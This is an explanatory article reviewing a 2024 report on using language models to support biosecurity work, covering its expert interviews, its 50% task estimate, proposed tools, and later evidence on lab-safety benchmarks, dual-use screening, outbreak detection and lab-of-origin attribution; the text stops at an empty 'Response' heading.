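# "Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" (2024) and the Johns Hopkins agenda for defensive AI

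## How the 2024 report was made and what nine experts said

*Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models: Defining Research Directions* is a 2024 report by Michael Chen, Martin Holub and Cameron Tice on how AI chatbots and similar systems could help people who protect the public from dangerous biological events. They interviewed nine biosecurity experts about their daily work and estimated which parts of that work a language model could affect. They also proposed five tools and listed public datasets for building them.

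Chen, Holub and Tice wrote the report as a project for BlueDot Impact's October 2023 course. On its page *Who we are*, BlueDot describes itself as a nonprofit startup that designs courses on emerging technologies, founded in Cambridge, UK, in August 2022 and now based in London. In 2023 it ran a pilot course on pandemics for 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. BlueDot published the report on its own site as one of the top submissions, under a title that has "AI Agents" in place of "Language Models". On 26 March 2024 Chen, under the username mic, posted the report on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, with a link to the paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers. Chen shared the link the same day on LessWrong, a related forum. The report puts the release of ChatGPT 14 months in the past, so it was written around the beginning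 of February 2024.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security neither wrote nor published the report, though people sometimes mistake it for the center's work. The center's site carries separate papers on the subject, such as *AI and biosecurity* (2024).

### Terms and starting idea

Biosecurity means measures to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous biological events, especially deliberate ones. Chen and colleagues use the word more broadly to include natural pandemics. They base part of their case for biosecurity on history. By their count, at least 15 epidemics in the past 500 years each killed more than a million people, an average of one every 33 years. Someone could also use biological engineering to design and build a pathogen, and they worry that AI could make this easier.

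A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns mainly from text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. Developers call an LLM an agent when they give it tools, such as a search engine, and let it carry out a series of steps by itself. Biological AI models are a separate family that learns mainly from genetic sequences or protein structures. The report is about LLMs. Its authors also see value in more specialised machine learning, such as software that helps trace an engineered organism to its laboratory of origin, but they do not cover it.

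LLMs sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The user can then check the answer against those passages. The method reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, because the collection may lack the right document or the model may misread the one it gets.

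Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a research policy term for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. AI assistance raises a similar problem, because a model that explains virology well to a vaccine developer could also explain it to an attacker. Chen and colleagues asked several security professionals to check their own text for DURC content before releasing it.

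The report starts from differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an ambitious version, in which society might delay all risky technologies, including advanced AI and synthetic biology, while it invests in safety research, but concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve. Chen and colleagues concentrate on what can start without a worldwide agreement, which is building technologies that help defenders, especially those the market would neglect. The 2023 US Executive Order on AI had called for an assessment of how AI could reduce biosecurity risks, but they found little research on the question and described the use of AI in defensive fields as under-explored. The subject has since drawn more attention, including a full chapter on AI-enabled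 innovation for biosecurity in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

### The hypothesis

Chen and colleagues note that far more people work on biosecurity than on bioterrorism. They therefore hypothesised that LLM assistants built for biosecurity workers could speed up protective work without adding to the danger.

They give no figures for either group, and the premise hardly needs any. It is less certain that a larger group of defenders gives defence the advantage. Suppose an assistant saves each of 1,000 defenders a tenth of their time. That is equivalent to 100 extra full-time staff, but their work protects people only after it has led to better detection, vaccines or rules, which can take years. An attacker may need to succeed only once. If the same assistant helped one attacker succeed who would otherwise have failed, the 100 extra staff might not make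 up for it. The authors know this objection and cite earlier work that describes LLMs in biotechnology as favouring offence.

So the hypothesis depends on a second premise, that defenders and attackers need different kinds of help. The authors argue that the work in many biosecurity jobs need not overlap with anything a bad actor does. This is easy to accept for an assistant that drafts a policy memo or compares a laboratory's safety form with the regulations. The authors extend the argument to several research fields that they think are purely beneficial. These include far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can inactivate airborne microbes in occupied rooms, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

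The premise gets weaker as an assistant needs to know more biology. Chen and colleagues concede that expertise in virology, for instance, could help both sides, so they recommend assistants for biosecurity but not faster progress in AI capabilities generally. Their interviews could show which tasks defenders have and whether LLMs were useful for them. They could not test the hypothesis, because they didn't measure how much an assistant helps defenders or how much it would help anyone else.

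### The interviews

Five of the nine experts worked for nonprofits or charities, two for companies or think tanks, one for an academic institution and one for a government or regulatory body. Three held leadership positions. All remain anonymous. BlueDot's note on the project describes it as four weeks long, while "Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" describes five weeks of research and interviews.

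The interviewers asked each expert about their role, the biosecurity tasks they regularly carried out and the expertise those tasks required. They then asked whether the expert used services such as ChatGPT at work and, if so, what had gone wrong or, if not, why not. Finally, they asked what an AI trained to be as helpful as possible to biosecurity researchers should do very well, what would be especially hard for it to do safely, and whether the expert's outlook on LLMs' effect on biosecurity was positive or negative.

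Seven of the nine experts used LLMs in their work, three of them frequently and four less often. The other two did not use them.

The experts had plenty of complaints:

- The models made things up, or were more creative than the job called for.
- References were missing or wrong.
- Answers were shallow and offered little insight.
- The models misjudged how much weight each consideration deserved.
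- They did not fully follow instructions, ignoring part of the input or overstepping limits the user had set.

The complaint about weight deserves the most attention. Chen and colleagues connect it with policy work, where unwritten rules, informal relationships and diverging interests determine much of the outcome. A model trained on every published document about a proposed regulation may still fail to predict which agency's objection will block it, because nobody wrote that down. Retrieval can help with invented facts and bad references, but it helps much less here because there may be no document to retrieve. Chen and colleagues blame many of the shortcomings on a lack of specialised preparation, as developers had tuned the available chatbots on human preferences that were not specific to biosecurity. The failure to follow instructions surprised them somewhat, and they expected it to fade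 as the technology developed.

"Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" does not record how many experts made each complaint or which models they had used. The complaints date from the winter of 2023–24, so they are good evidence of what put professionals off at the time but poor evidence about any later system.

On the last question, the experts leaned towards expecting AI to increase biological risk rather than reduce it. This is awkward for a report that recommends building more AI tools, and the authors mention it briefly in their conclusion, without a count, as a reason to forecast how AI will help each side. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) later took up part of that task. The interview question was about LLMs, but the conclusion refers to advances in AI, which also include biological models. The authors also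 don't report separately what the experts thought would be hard for an AI to do safely, though those answers would have borne directly on the hypothesis.

A pessimistic outlook is consistent with the proposal. Someone can expect AI to raise the overall risk and, for that reason, want defenders to get good tools early. "Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" takes roughly this position.

### Where the 50% comes from

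The report's best-known estimate is that about half of the interviewees' biosecurity tasks have high potential for automation with LLMs. Chen and colleagues reached it by sorting the tasks the experts described into 15 kinds and starring those where they saw high potential for LLM impact.

| Kind of work | Starred | Not starred |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and analysing information | Reading papers and reports; reviewing safety forms; monitoring news | Interviewing stakeholders |
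| Synthesising information | Writing summaries and reports; writing op-eds, memos and blog posts | Setting scientific priorities |
| Communication | Messaging and social media; e-mails | Networking and forming alliances; leadership |
| Operations | Preparing meetings | Calling people; updating website content; holding meetings |

Eight of the 15 tasks have a star (53%), which the authors round to 50%. The experts supplied the tasks, but the authors assigned the stars and published no criterion for them. Some of the choices are debatable. For example, preparing a meeting has a star, but updating a website does not, even though it is largely writing and editing.

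The figure is a count of task types, all weighted equally. Converting it to a share of working time requires knowing how long people spend on each task. Let w be the fraction of the week that a task takes up, and let s be 1 if the task has a star and 0 if it does not. The exposed share of the week is then the sum of w × s over all 15 tasks. The report's figure equals this sum when every w is 1/15, but no expert spends the same amount of time on every task, from calling people to reading papers.

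Calculating the actual time saved requires one more number for each task, the fraction r of its time that the model saves after subtracting the time spent checking the output. The total saving is the sum of w × s × r. In an invented example, an official who spends 30% of the week on starred tasks and saves a third of that time saves 10% of the week. An analyst who spends 80% of the week on starred tasks and saves half of that time saves 40%. Both results are consistent with the same eight stars out of 15. If the model invents references, r can be small or even negative, because someone has to check every reference.

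The result also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Counting e-mails and messaging as one task, and all the writing as another, would have given six out of 13, or 46%, with the same judgements. That is still about half. But splitting meetings and alliance-building, which take up much of many senior people's time, into more tasks could lower the figure considerably.

Beside the table, Chen and colleagues write of tasks that LLMs have a high potential to affect, but the abstract refers to a high potential for automation. The first claim is much safer, because an LLM may change how someone reviews a safety form by flagging doubtful entries, but that person still has to review the form. A summary that the EA Forum Team generated automatically and posted under the report went further, saying that the interviews had "revealed" the figure of about 50%, although Chen and colleagues had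 estimated it themselves. As a more rigorous approach, they suggest listing biosecurity tasks comprehensively, on the model of the occupational database O*NET, assessing how far LLMs could automate each one, and ranking the tasks by how much they reduce catastrophic biological risk. The ranking would account for differences in importance that even a perfect time diary would miss, since an hour spent on the right safety review may matter more than a month of e-mails.

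The authors also starred four of the ten skills they listed: processing large volumes of information, assimilating new information, writing for a range of audiences, and knowing the formal procedures of policy-making. They did not star interviewing, working among people with different political views, networking, setting priorities, conveying a mission, or knowing how policy-making works informally. In their judgement, 40% of the listed skills could benefit, though this count is again unweighted.

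The authors say they compiled the skills list by asking the experts which skills they had improved most since entering the field, and they present the answers as skills important for biosecurity. The skills people improve most can differ from the skills important for their work. For example, a microbiologist who moves into policy already knows microbiology but has to learn politics, and so will name politics. The prominence of interpersonal skills on the list may partly reflect what formal education leaves out.

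### What a sample of nine can support

Nine conversations are a reasonable way to collect common problems. If 30% of a profession has a complaint and an interviewer talks to nine members at random, the chance that none of them has it is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4%. If only 10% have the complaint, the chance of missing it is 39%. The list of shortcomings therefore probably includes those that are widespread among people like the interviewees, but it may well lack rarer ones that matter.

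Nine experts are too few to estimate percentages for the field precisely. Even if they had been selected at random, finding seven LLM users among them would give a standard 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97% for the share of the field that uses LLMs. For frequent use, reported by three of the nine, the interval would be 7% to 70%.

The nine experts were not selected at random, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, though they credit the network of professionals around the BlueDot course with helping them understand the field. People in contact with an organisation that teaches about emerging technologies may well have tried chatbots earlier than a typical hospital epidemiologist, and may worry about AI more. If so, both the usage figure and the level of pessimism are too high for the profession as a whole, but the interviews cannot show whether this is the case.

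The make-up of the group shows most clearly in the list of tasks, which are office work: reading, writing, meetings and calls. None involves sequencing a sample, running an outbreak investigation or testing a vaccine, and reviewing safety forms is about the closest to laboratory work. This is unsurprising, since five of the nine interviewees came from nonprofits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection does not cover all promising areas of biosecurity. "Half of biosecurity tasks" therefore means half of the task types in one part of the field, where text is the main product and an LLM is most likely to be useful. Chen and colleagues call the interviews exploratory and the report "an initial foray", and the evidence supports that description.

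## The tools the report proposed and how such tools have performed

Chen and colleagues asked their interviewees what they wanted from an AI system, added ideas of their own and described the five they rated highest:

- A research assistant would take a question, search a curated collection of biosecurity papers and answer from what it found. The model for it was Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers, but with better selection of sources. It would also list the groups that a proposal affects and suggest likely counter-arguments with replies.
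- A policy chatbot would propose ideas that a government could implement, list stakeholders, open calls and funding, and turn all this and the user's own material into a draft. Its training data would include past policy proposals, both successful and failed.
- A dual-use reviewer would read a research proposal, look for ways someone could misuse the results and, where possible, suggest a safer version of the work.
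- A style tool would rewrite a text for a particular reader, allowing for that person's role, status and political views, or for a format such as a memo or blog post.
- A virtual laboratory safety officer would compare experimental plans and lab books with safety protocols and point out problems. With a model that can process images, it would also check video footage for unsafe practices.

"Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" suggested that a team could prototype these tools with prompting (carefully written instructions to an existing model), retrieval and a well-designed interface. Later versions could be agents with custom biosecurity tools, or models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task.

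Fine-tuning needs data, so "Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models" also comes with a list of more than 75 public datasets on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a wishlist of datasets that do not yet exist. Some of the most useful data may be hard to publish. The best training data for a dual-use reviewer, for instance, would be real proposals paired with the decisions of expert committees, which institutions have good reasons to keep confidential.

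The policy chatbot and the style tool are hard to score because there is no reference answer to compare a memo against. Developers could test a chatbot by having it predict which past proposals failed, but its training data may already include the outcomes. Researchers can check the output of the other three tools against references or expert judgement.

### Searching and summarising research

The closest evidence on the research assistant comes from medicine. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Ten of them (32%) documented invented or contradictory content, including fake citations, and 19 (61%) documented incomplete answers. Because these are shares of studies rather than answers, they confirm that the 2024 interviewees' complaints were widespread but don't show how often a user would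 run into the problem. In one comparison of 14 models on antibiotic prescribing, citation accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, so users who picked the right model could already avoid bad references on some tasks.

Chen and colleagues put much of their hope in retrieval, but the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues supports them less than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, retrieval raised specificity, the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, from 35% to 75%. The body of the review traces this gain to a study of catheter infections in which the model was given missing parts of the patients' records. This shows that having the right documents helps, but a search program still has to find them. On guideline questions, specialised retrieval tools scored only slightly higher than general-purpose models, 94.4% against 92.9%. Two thirds of the review's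 31 studies used invented or curated cases, which are tidier than real ones.

Filtering papers for a person to read is an easier task for LLMs. The research group Epoch AI used them this way for a survey of biological AI models. According to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, its searches returned roughly 34,000 results, which it filtered with AI assistance, first by title and abstract and then by full text. A filtering mistake can exclude a relevant paper, but it doesn't add an invented fact to the survey.

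Newer models still need checking. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) list hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the characteristic failures of LLMs in life science. They advise researchers to scale their checking to the risk.

### Laboratory safety

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, built a test of what a virtual safety officer would need to know. The version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 19 models and has four parts:

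| Task | Items | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with an image | 133 | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Listing the hazards in a described laboratory | 1,616 | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |
| Predicting what an unsafe action would cause | 1,512 | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |

Listing hazards is the task closest to the proposed tool's job. The model reads a description of a laboratory, lists what could go wrong, and is scored on how much of an expert-checked reference list it covers. GPT-4o-mini did best partly because it wrote long answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A tool that flagged everything would do well on the unrestricted test, but staff in a real laboratory would quickly lose patience with it.

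The models covered common hazards fairly well, averaging 70%, but averaged only 53% on improper operation, which a reviewer of lab books most needs to notice. On the multiple-choice questions, the most common problem across all models was misjudging safety priorities. In one scenario about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns from spills and the health effects of the vapour. The 2024 interviewees had complained that models misjudge how much weight each consideration deserves, and the models showed the same weakness here, where no politics or unwritten rules were involved.

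The results also suggest how to build the tool. Step-by-step prompting made little difference on the text questions, and standard retrieval lowered the accuracy of most models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages, though accurate, distracted the models from details of the scenario. Retrieval probably helps more when the answer is in a document, such as a clinical guideline, than when the model has to identify what is wrong in a particular room. Fine-tuning worked better. It raised the scores of a small model, Llama-3-8B, by 5–10% on the matching tests and brought it close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at listing hazards. The researchers did not try fine-tuning large models.

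All 19 models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher. The benchmark also mixes biology with chemistry and physics. It covers accidents, so a high score would be weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

The evidence for the video part of the proposal is less direct. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting as laboratory robots, which must perceive a hazard and then refrain from the unsafe action. It found a large gap between the safety knowledge the models showed in writing and how safely they acted. A tool that only watches video must also perceive the hazard, though it doesn't have to act.

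Some researchers already rely on general chatbots for this kind of advice. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% regularly used LLMs for experimental design and more than 30% put moderate to high trust in the suggestions. A specialised safety officer could therefore improve on general chatbots even if it were much less capable than a human expert.

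### Reviewing research for dual-use concerns

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, built something close to the dual-use reviewer, although they applied it to preprints, papers posted before peer review. They started with 52,713 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv. A keyword filter based on official lists of dangerous agents and on policy terms kept 2,361 of them, and the researchers took the 1,000 most recent. GPT-4.1 then scored each paper's title and abstract three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The pipeline flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

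It flagged 232 papers, or 23%. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale check by human experts, so they could not say how many flags were justified or how many worrying papers the model missed. They also ran the pipeline on 500 biology preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random papers from a server that mostly carries other sciences. The average scores were close to zero, which is reassuring, but this was a fairly easy test. It is harder to tell worrying pathogen research from ordinary pathogen research.

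Sharma and colleagues also measured whether the model agreed with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The usual minimum is 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached about 0.67 or more on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. The choice of model mattered even more, as GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average score of 1.16, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. Two institutions using the same threshold of 3 but different models could get very different lists.

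One of the interviewees' 2024 complaints, that chatbots ignored parts of their instructions, seems to have eased. The pipeline depends on a model that applies long scoring instructions to thousands of inputs and returns its answers in a fixed format, which the chatbots they described could hardly have done reliably.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should read first. The evidence supports this more modest role better than it supports having the tools review proposals themselves.

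### One proposal, step by step

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a university scientist who applies for federal money to study a pathogen to state in writing whether the work is, or could become, "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Roughly, this is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. A dual-use reviewer would be most useful just before the scientist signs that statement. It would compare the plan with the definition and mark passages for an expert to check.

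If the scientist answers "no", the application goes ahead as usual, though a federal review body may audit up to 25% of such answers each year. If the answer is "possibly", the scientist and a committee of at least five experts write a first analysis of risks and benefits. An agency considering the project then asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and the federal body makes a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

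A false alarm therefore delays the scientist by months and takes up many hours of the committee's time. The disruption can be worse when the rules are changing. NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) that projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until it had new procedures. In 2025, an internal NIH review had led to the suspension of more than 40 awards. According to the Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, and many were basic science. Nothing suggests that AI played a part, but a tool that raises too many false alarms could cause similar disruption.

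A missed case can have far worse consequences. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. In the worst case, the research contributes to an outbreak. The tool could also make a miss more likely if the scientist treats the absence of a warning as clearance and stops considering whether the work is dangerous.

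Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals need expert review. The tool catches nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, so the committee receives 108 proposals, 99 of them false alarms. If five members spend two hours each on every proposal they receive, they spend a total of 1,080 hours instead of the 10,000 it would take to read everything, but they miss one proposal that needed review.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a proposal needs review, M the harm from missing it and F the harm from a false alarm. Sending the proposal to the committee makes sense when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the committee should see every proposal with more than a 1% chance of needing review. Such a low threshold works only if the tool's probabilities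 are accurate, and scores that change from one run to the next are a poor basis for them.

The tool's accuracy also cannot be measured where experts disagree about what the policy's definition covers. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. A tool's criteria can also become outdated when the rules change. Sharma and colleagues took many of theirs from the 2024 US policy, and two months after their paper appeared, the new policy replaced the 2024 one, as ASPR, the US government's health preparedness office, announced.

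Chen and colleagues liked the idea of putting the tool into grant applications because many biologists may not think seriously about dual use, but they warned that it must not inspire bioterrorism. To test a proposal for misuse, the model has to work out how someone could misuse it, and a detailed answer would give that idea to a person who may never have thought of it. Someone with bad intentions could also submit other people's harmless research to collect the answers. These worries are realistic, since *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models turned constructive research into technically plausible proposals for harmful work. The models also differed systematically when they judged such proposals, so filtering one model's output with another would be only a partial safeguard.

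A safer tool would show the applicant only which part of the definition might apply and send the case to a human reviewer. It would also be less helpful, since a scientist who doesn't know the exact concern will find it harder to redesign the experiment. A fixed questionnaire avoids much of the problem because experts can vet every question beforehand. On the EA Forum, Daniel Greene, then at the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, recommended one such questionnaire, the Dual-Use Quickscan from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office.

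### The inventory, the prototypes and the competition

Chen and colleagues proposed several lines of further research, three of which concern how to turn ideas into working tools.

The first is the ranked inventory of biosecurity tasks. The benchmarks above cover only parts of it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, worked with a university's safety staff to divide laboratory safety into four categories and ten subcategories, but these don't show whether laboratory safety should take priority over other tasks, such as policy analysis.

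Their second proposal was to build prototypes and improve them with user feedback. They suggested that AI companies hire experts to produce training data for biosecurity, as OpenAI had done for software engineering. The preprint pipeline and the fine-tuned safety model are prototypes, but their developers scored the models' answers rather than the work of people using them. A more informative trial would randomly assign proposals to committees with and without the tool, then compare how long the committees took and what problems they missed. Sharma and colleagues plan a preliminary step, comparing their model's scores with expert labels.

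The third proposal was a public competition modelled on the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year US contest for AI systems that improve the security of critical software. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025. The format would be harder to copy for biosecurity. Organisers of a software contest can plant flaws in a program and check automatically whether a system finds and repairs them. A contest for laboratory safety officers could similarly plant errors in lab books. For dual-use reviewers, the organisers would need a realistic collection of worrying proposals, which they could not safely publish.

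## The Johns Hopkins agenda: detection, attribution and response

AIxBio is a policy term for the overlap between AI and biotechnology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, part of the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore, collects its work on the subject on its *AIxBio* page. The publication list has two entries for "AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security", dated 6 August 2024 and 22 February 2026. The title's focus on opportunities is unusual on the list, where eight of the 12 entries have titles about risks or governance. The remaining two concern US genomic surveillance and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics).

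The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes its general case for defensive AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025), a one-page brief for policymakers. The center hopes AI will speed up outbreak detection and the development of medicines and vaccines, and names three bottlenecks: too few people who know both AI and biology, limited access to computing power, and a shortage of good data.

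This agenda differs from the one in "Enhancing Biosecurity with Language Models", in which Chen and colleagues proposed tools for desk work and review and set specialised machine learning aside. The center covers biological AI models as well as LLMs, and much of what it hopes for depends on the biological models. The two agendas can coexist. In *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) list laboratory safety alongside early warning and vaccine discovery among the defensive uses of AI.

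### Detection

Software scanned the news for outbreaks long before LLMs. HealthMap, which dates from the 2000s, collects online media reports, discards the irrelevant ones and classifies the rest. The National Academies credit it with detecting early COVID-19 cases in China as a "cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown etiology".

An LLM can do the same job with written instructions in place of much of the task-specific training. It reads each text and records the place, date, symptoms, number of people affected and whether anyone has been diagnosed. Other software merges duplicates and compares the counts with the usual level, and an epidemiologist investigates anything unusual. In clinical notes, the model can find details, such as recent travel, that a doctor typed but never entered as a code. People may post about symptoms on social media before anyone sees a doctor, but they also joke,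 repeat the news and misdiagnose themselves.

Errors do less damage here than in a literature review. Suppose a model finds 50 notes a week that mention unexplained pneumonia. Ten of these are mistakes, and the model misses a fifth of the real cases. The weekly count typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 50) by chance. If an outbreak adds 30 cases, the model catches 24 and the count rises to 74, far outside the normal range. An outbreak of five cases adds only four notes, too few to stand out from chance variation. A steady error rate is therefore tolerable, but a software update that changes the error rate could look like an outbreak.

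Models that read genetic sequences can tell which organism is present in a sample, such as a swab or wastewater, whereas text shows only that people are ill. A sequencing programme can in principle find a pathogen before any doctor has noticed a new disease, but someone has to collect the sample and pay for the sequencing. According to the National Academies, deep learning can already identify known pathogens quickly from genomic data. Working out what an unfamiliar organism can do will require larger and better datasets. The National Academies also describe models that combine genomes with case data, for instance to infer when a disease entered a region.

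PandemicLLM combines several of these sources, though its purpose is forecasting. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how it works. A small neural network converts the recent series of hospital admissions into a form that the language model can use. The language model receives this together with public health policies and genomic surveillance data written out as text. It then predicts the trend in hospitalisations one week and three weeks ahead by choosing from ordered categories. This is a good use of an LLM because a new policy or variant is easy to describe in words and hard to fit into a conventional equation. But the method needs a disease that doctors have already recognised and hospitals are counting, so it can help only after detection.

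Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, tested a system for monitoring social media. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen 2.5 family to classify posts about health measures and called the result PH-LLM. They scored it mainly with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of posts in the category that the model finds):

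F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The largest version of PH-LLM averaged 57.9% on 19 English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. On 20 tasks in other languages, it averaged 61.4% and GPT-4o averaged 59.1%. The models were given no worked examples. PH-LLM's scores varied widely by task. It scored 91.2% at distinguishing personal stories from news, but 24.2% at spotting false facts about COVID-19 and its prevention. GPT-4o and the other large models it beat date from 2024, so a current general-purpose model might well outperform it. Its more lasting advantage is that a health department can run it on its own computers, which costs less and keeps the data in-house.

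PH-LLM's tasks concern vaccine attitudes, misinformation and hate speech. The model could help officials see why people are refusing a vaccine, but its results on these tasks are weak evidence of whether an LLM would notice a new disease. A fair test of detection would give the system old news and clinical notes in chronological order, then measure how many days before the official announcement it raised an alarm and how many false alarms it raised. Even a very good model would depend on what people record. Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, argue that AI speeds up some analyses while exposing persistent weaknesses in data systems and surveillance.

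### Attribution

Attribution means working out whether an event was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US investigators spent nearly a decade and $100 million on the question. The National Academy of Sciences still concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

Engineered DNA offers an extra clue to its origin because genetic engineers tend to reuse particular control sequences, ways of encoding a given protein, and methods of joining fragments. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, found that the combination of these choices can reveal the designer, though often no single choice does. They trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from Addgene, a repository where laboratories deposit plasmids, small DNA molecules widely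 used in genetic engineering. The network identified the correct laboratory 48% of the time.

*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 70%. The researchers borrowed a method from text compression that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of symbols until it has a vocabulary of 1,000 DNA "words". LLMs commonly split text in a similar way. A neural network then read 100 random stretches of each plasmid, along with six simple traits such as growth temperature, and gave every laboratory a probability, and the researchers averaged the results. A simpler model correctly identified the country of origin, from 33 countries other than the US, 75.8% of the time.

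Investigators also need to know how far to trust the probabilities. Suppose a model favours laboratory A over laboratory B by 8 to 1, while independent intelligence is four times as likely if B was the source. Together they favour A by 2 to 1. If the model is overconfident and the odds should have been 3 to 1, the same intelligence makes B the likelier source. Alley and colleagues corrected for overconfidence with a single number, the temperature T. The network gives each laboratory i a raw score z, and its probability becomes

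p(i) = exp(z(i) ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z(j) ÷ T) over all laboratories j

A higher T spreads probability more evenly. After T was fitted on separate data, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 4.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

A public contest from July to November 2020, in which 299 teams worked with 81,833 plasmids, improved accuracy further. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes the results and lists the Johns Hopkins center among its affiliations. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) got good results by matching DNA fragments directly, without a neural network. Their program also shows which fragments led to its answer, which would matter in court.

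| System | First guess correct | Right laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Contest winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Prizewinning models combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

Ruling laboratories out can be as useful as naming one. The combined model's top 177 candidates included the right one 99% of the time, so an investigator could set aside about 87% of the 1,314 categories. The contest did not reward accurate probabilities. Three of the four prizewinners gave probabilities that were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points, much worse than the model from Alley and colleagues.

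Language models trained on DNA have since contributed to laboratory-of-origin prediction. *PlasmidGPT* (2026) describes one trained on 153,208 plasmid sequences from Addgene and reports state-of-the-art results. According to Hugging Face's *PlasmidGPT* page, the model has the same basic design as GPT-2, an early text model, and 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. LLMs trained on text do not appear to have contributed so far. They may be more useful for the rest of an investigation, where people have to compare shipping records, interviews and intelligence reports.

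All these scores come from an easy version of the problem. Every sequence in the contest was an engineered plasmid from a laboratory that had willingly deposited it. Even so, about 2,400 of the 3,751 laboratories had contributed fewer than ten plasmids, and the organisers pooled them into one "unknown" category. A real investigator might have a damaged sample of a virus and not know whether anyone had engineered it, and some engineering methods leave no detectable trace. The person responsible might also have tried to hide the evidence or frame another laboratory.

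The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) proposes ways to bring attribution research closer to real cases. It suggests starting with viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells and cannot replicate. The repository Addgene has just over 1,000 of them, and a capable system would need 10 to 100 times as many, with at least ten from each of several thousand laboratories. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing from such repositories, and collecting their sequences would create a security risk, so the article suggests that government agencies may have to take over this work. For secret laboratories, it proposes predicting the country or region, assuming that nearby laboratories share methods. That assumption is untested for secret laboratories, and more than half of Addgene's plasmids come from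 the US.

### Response

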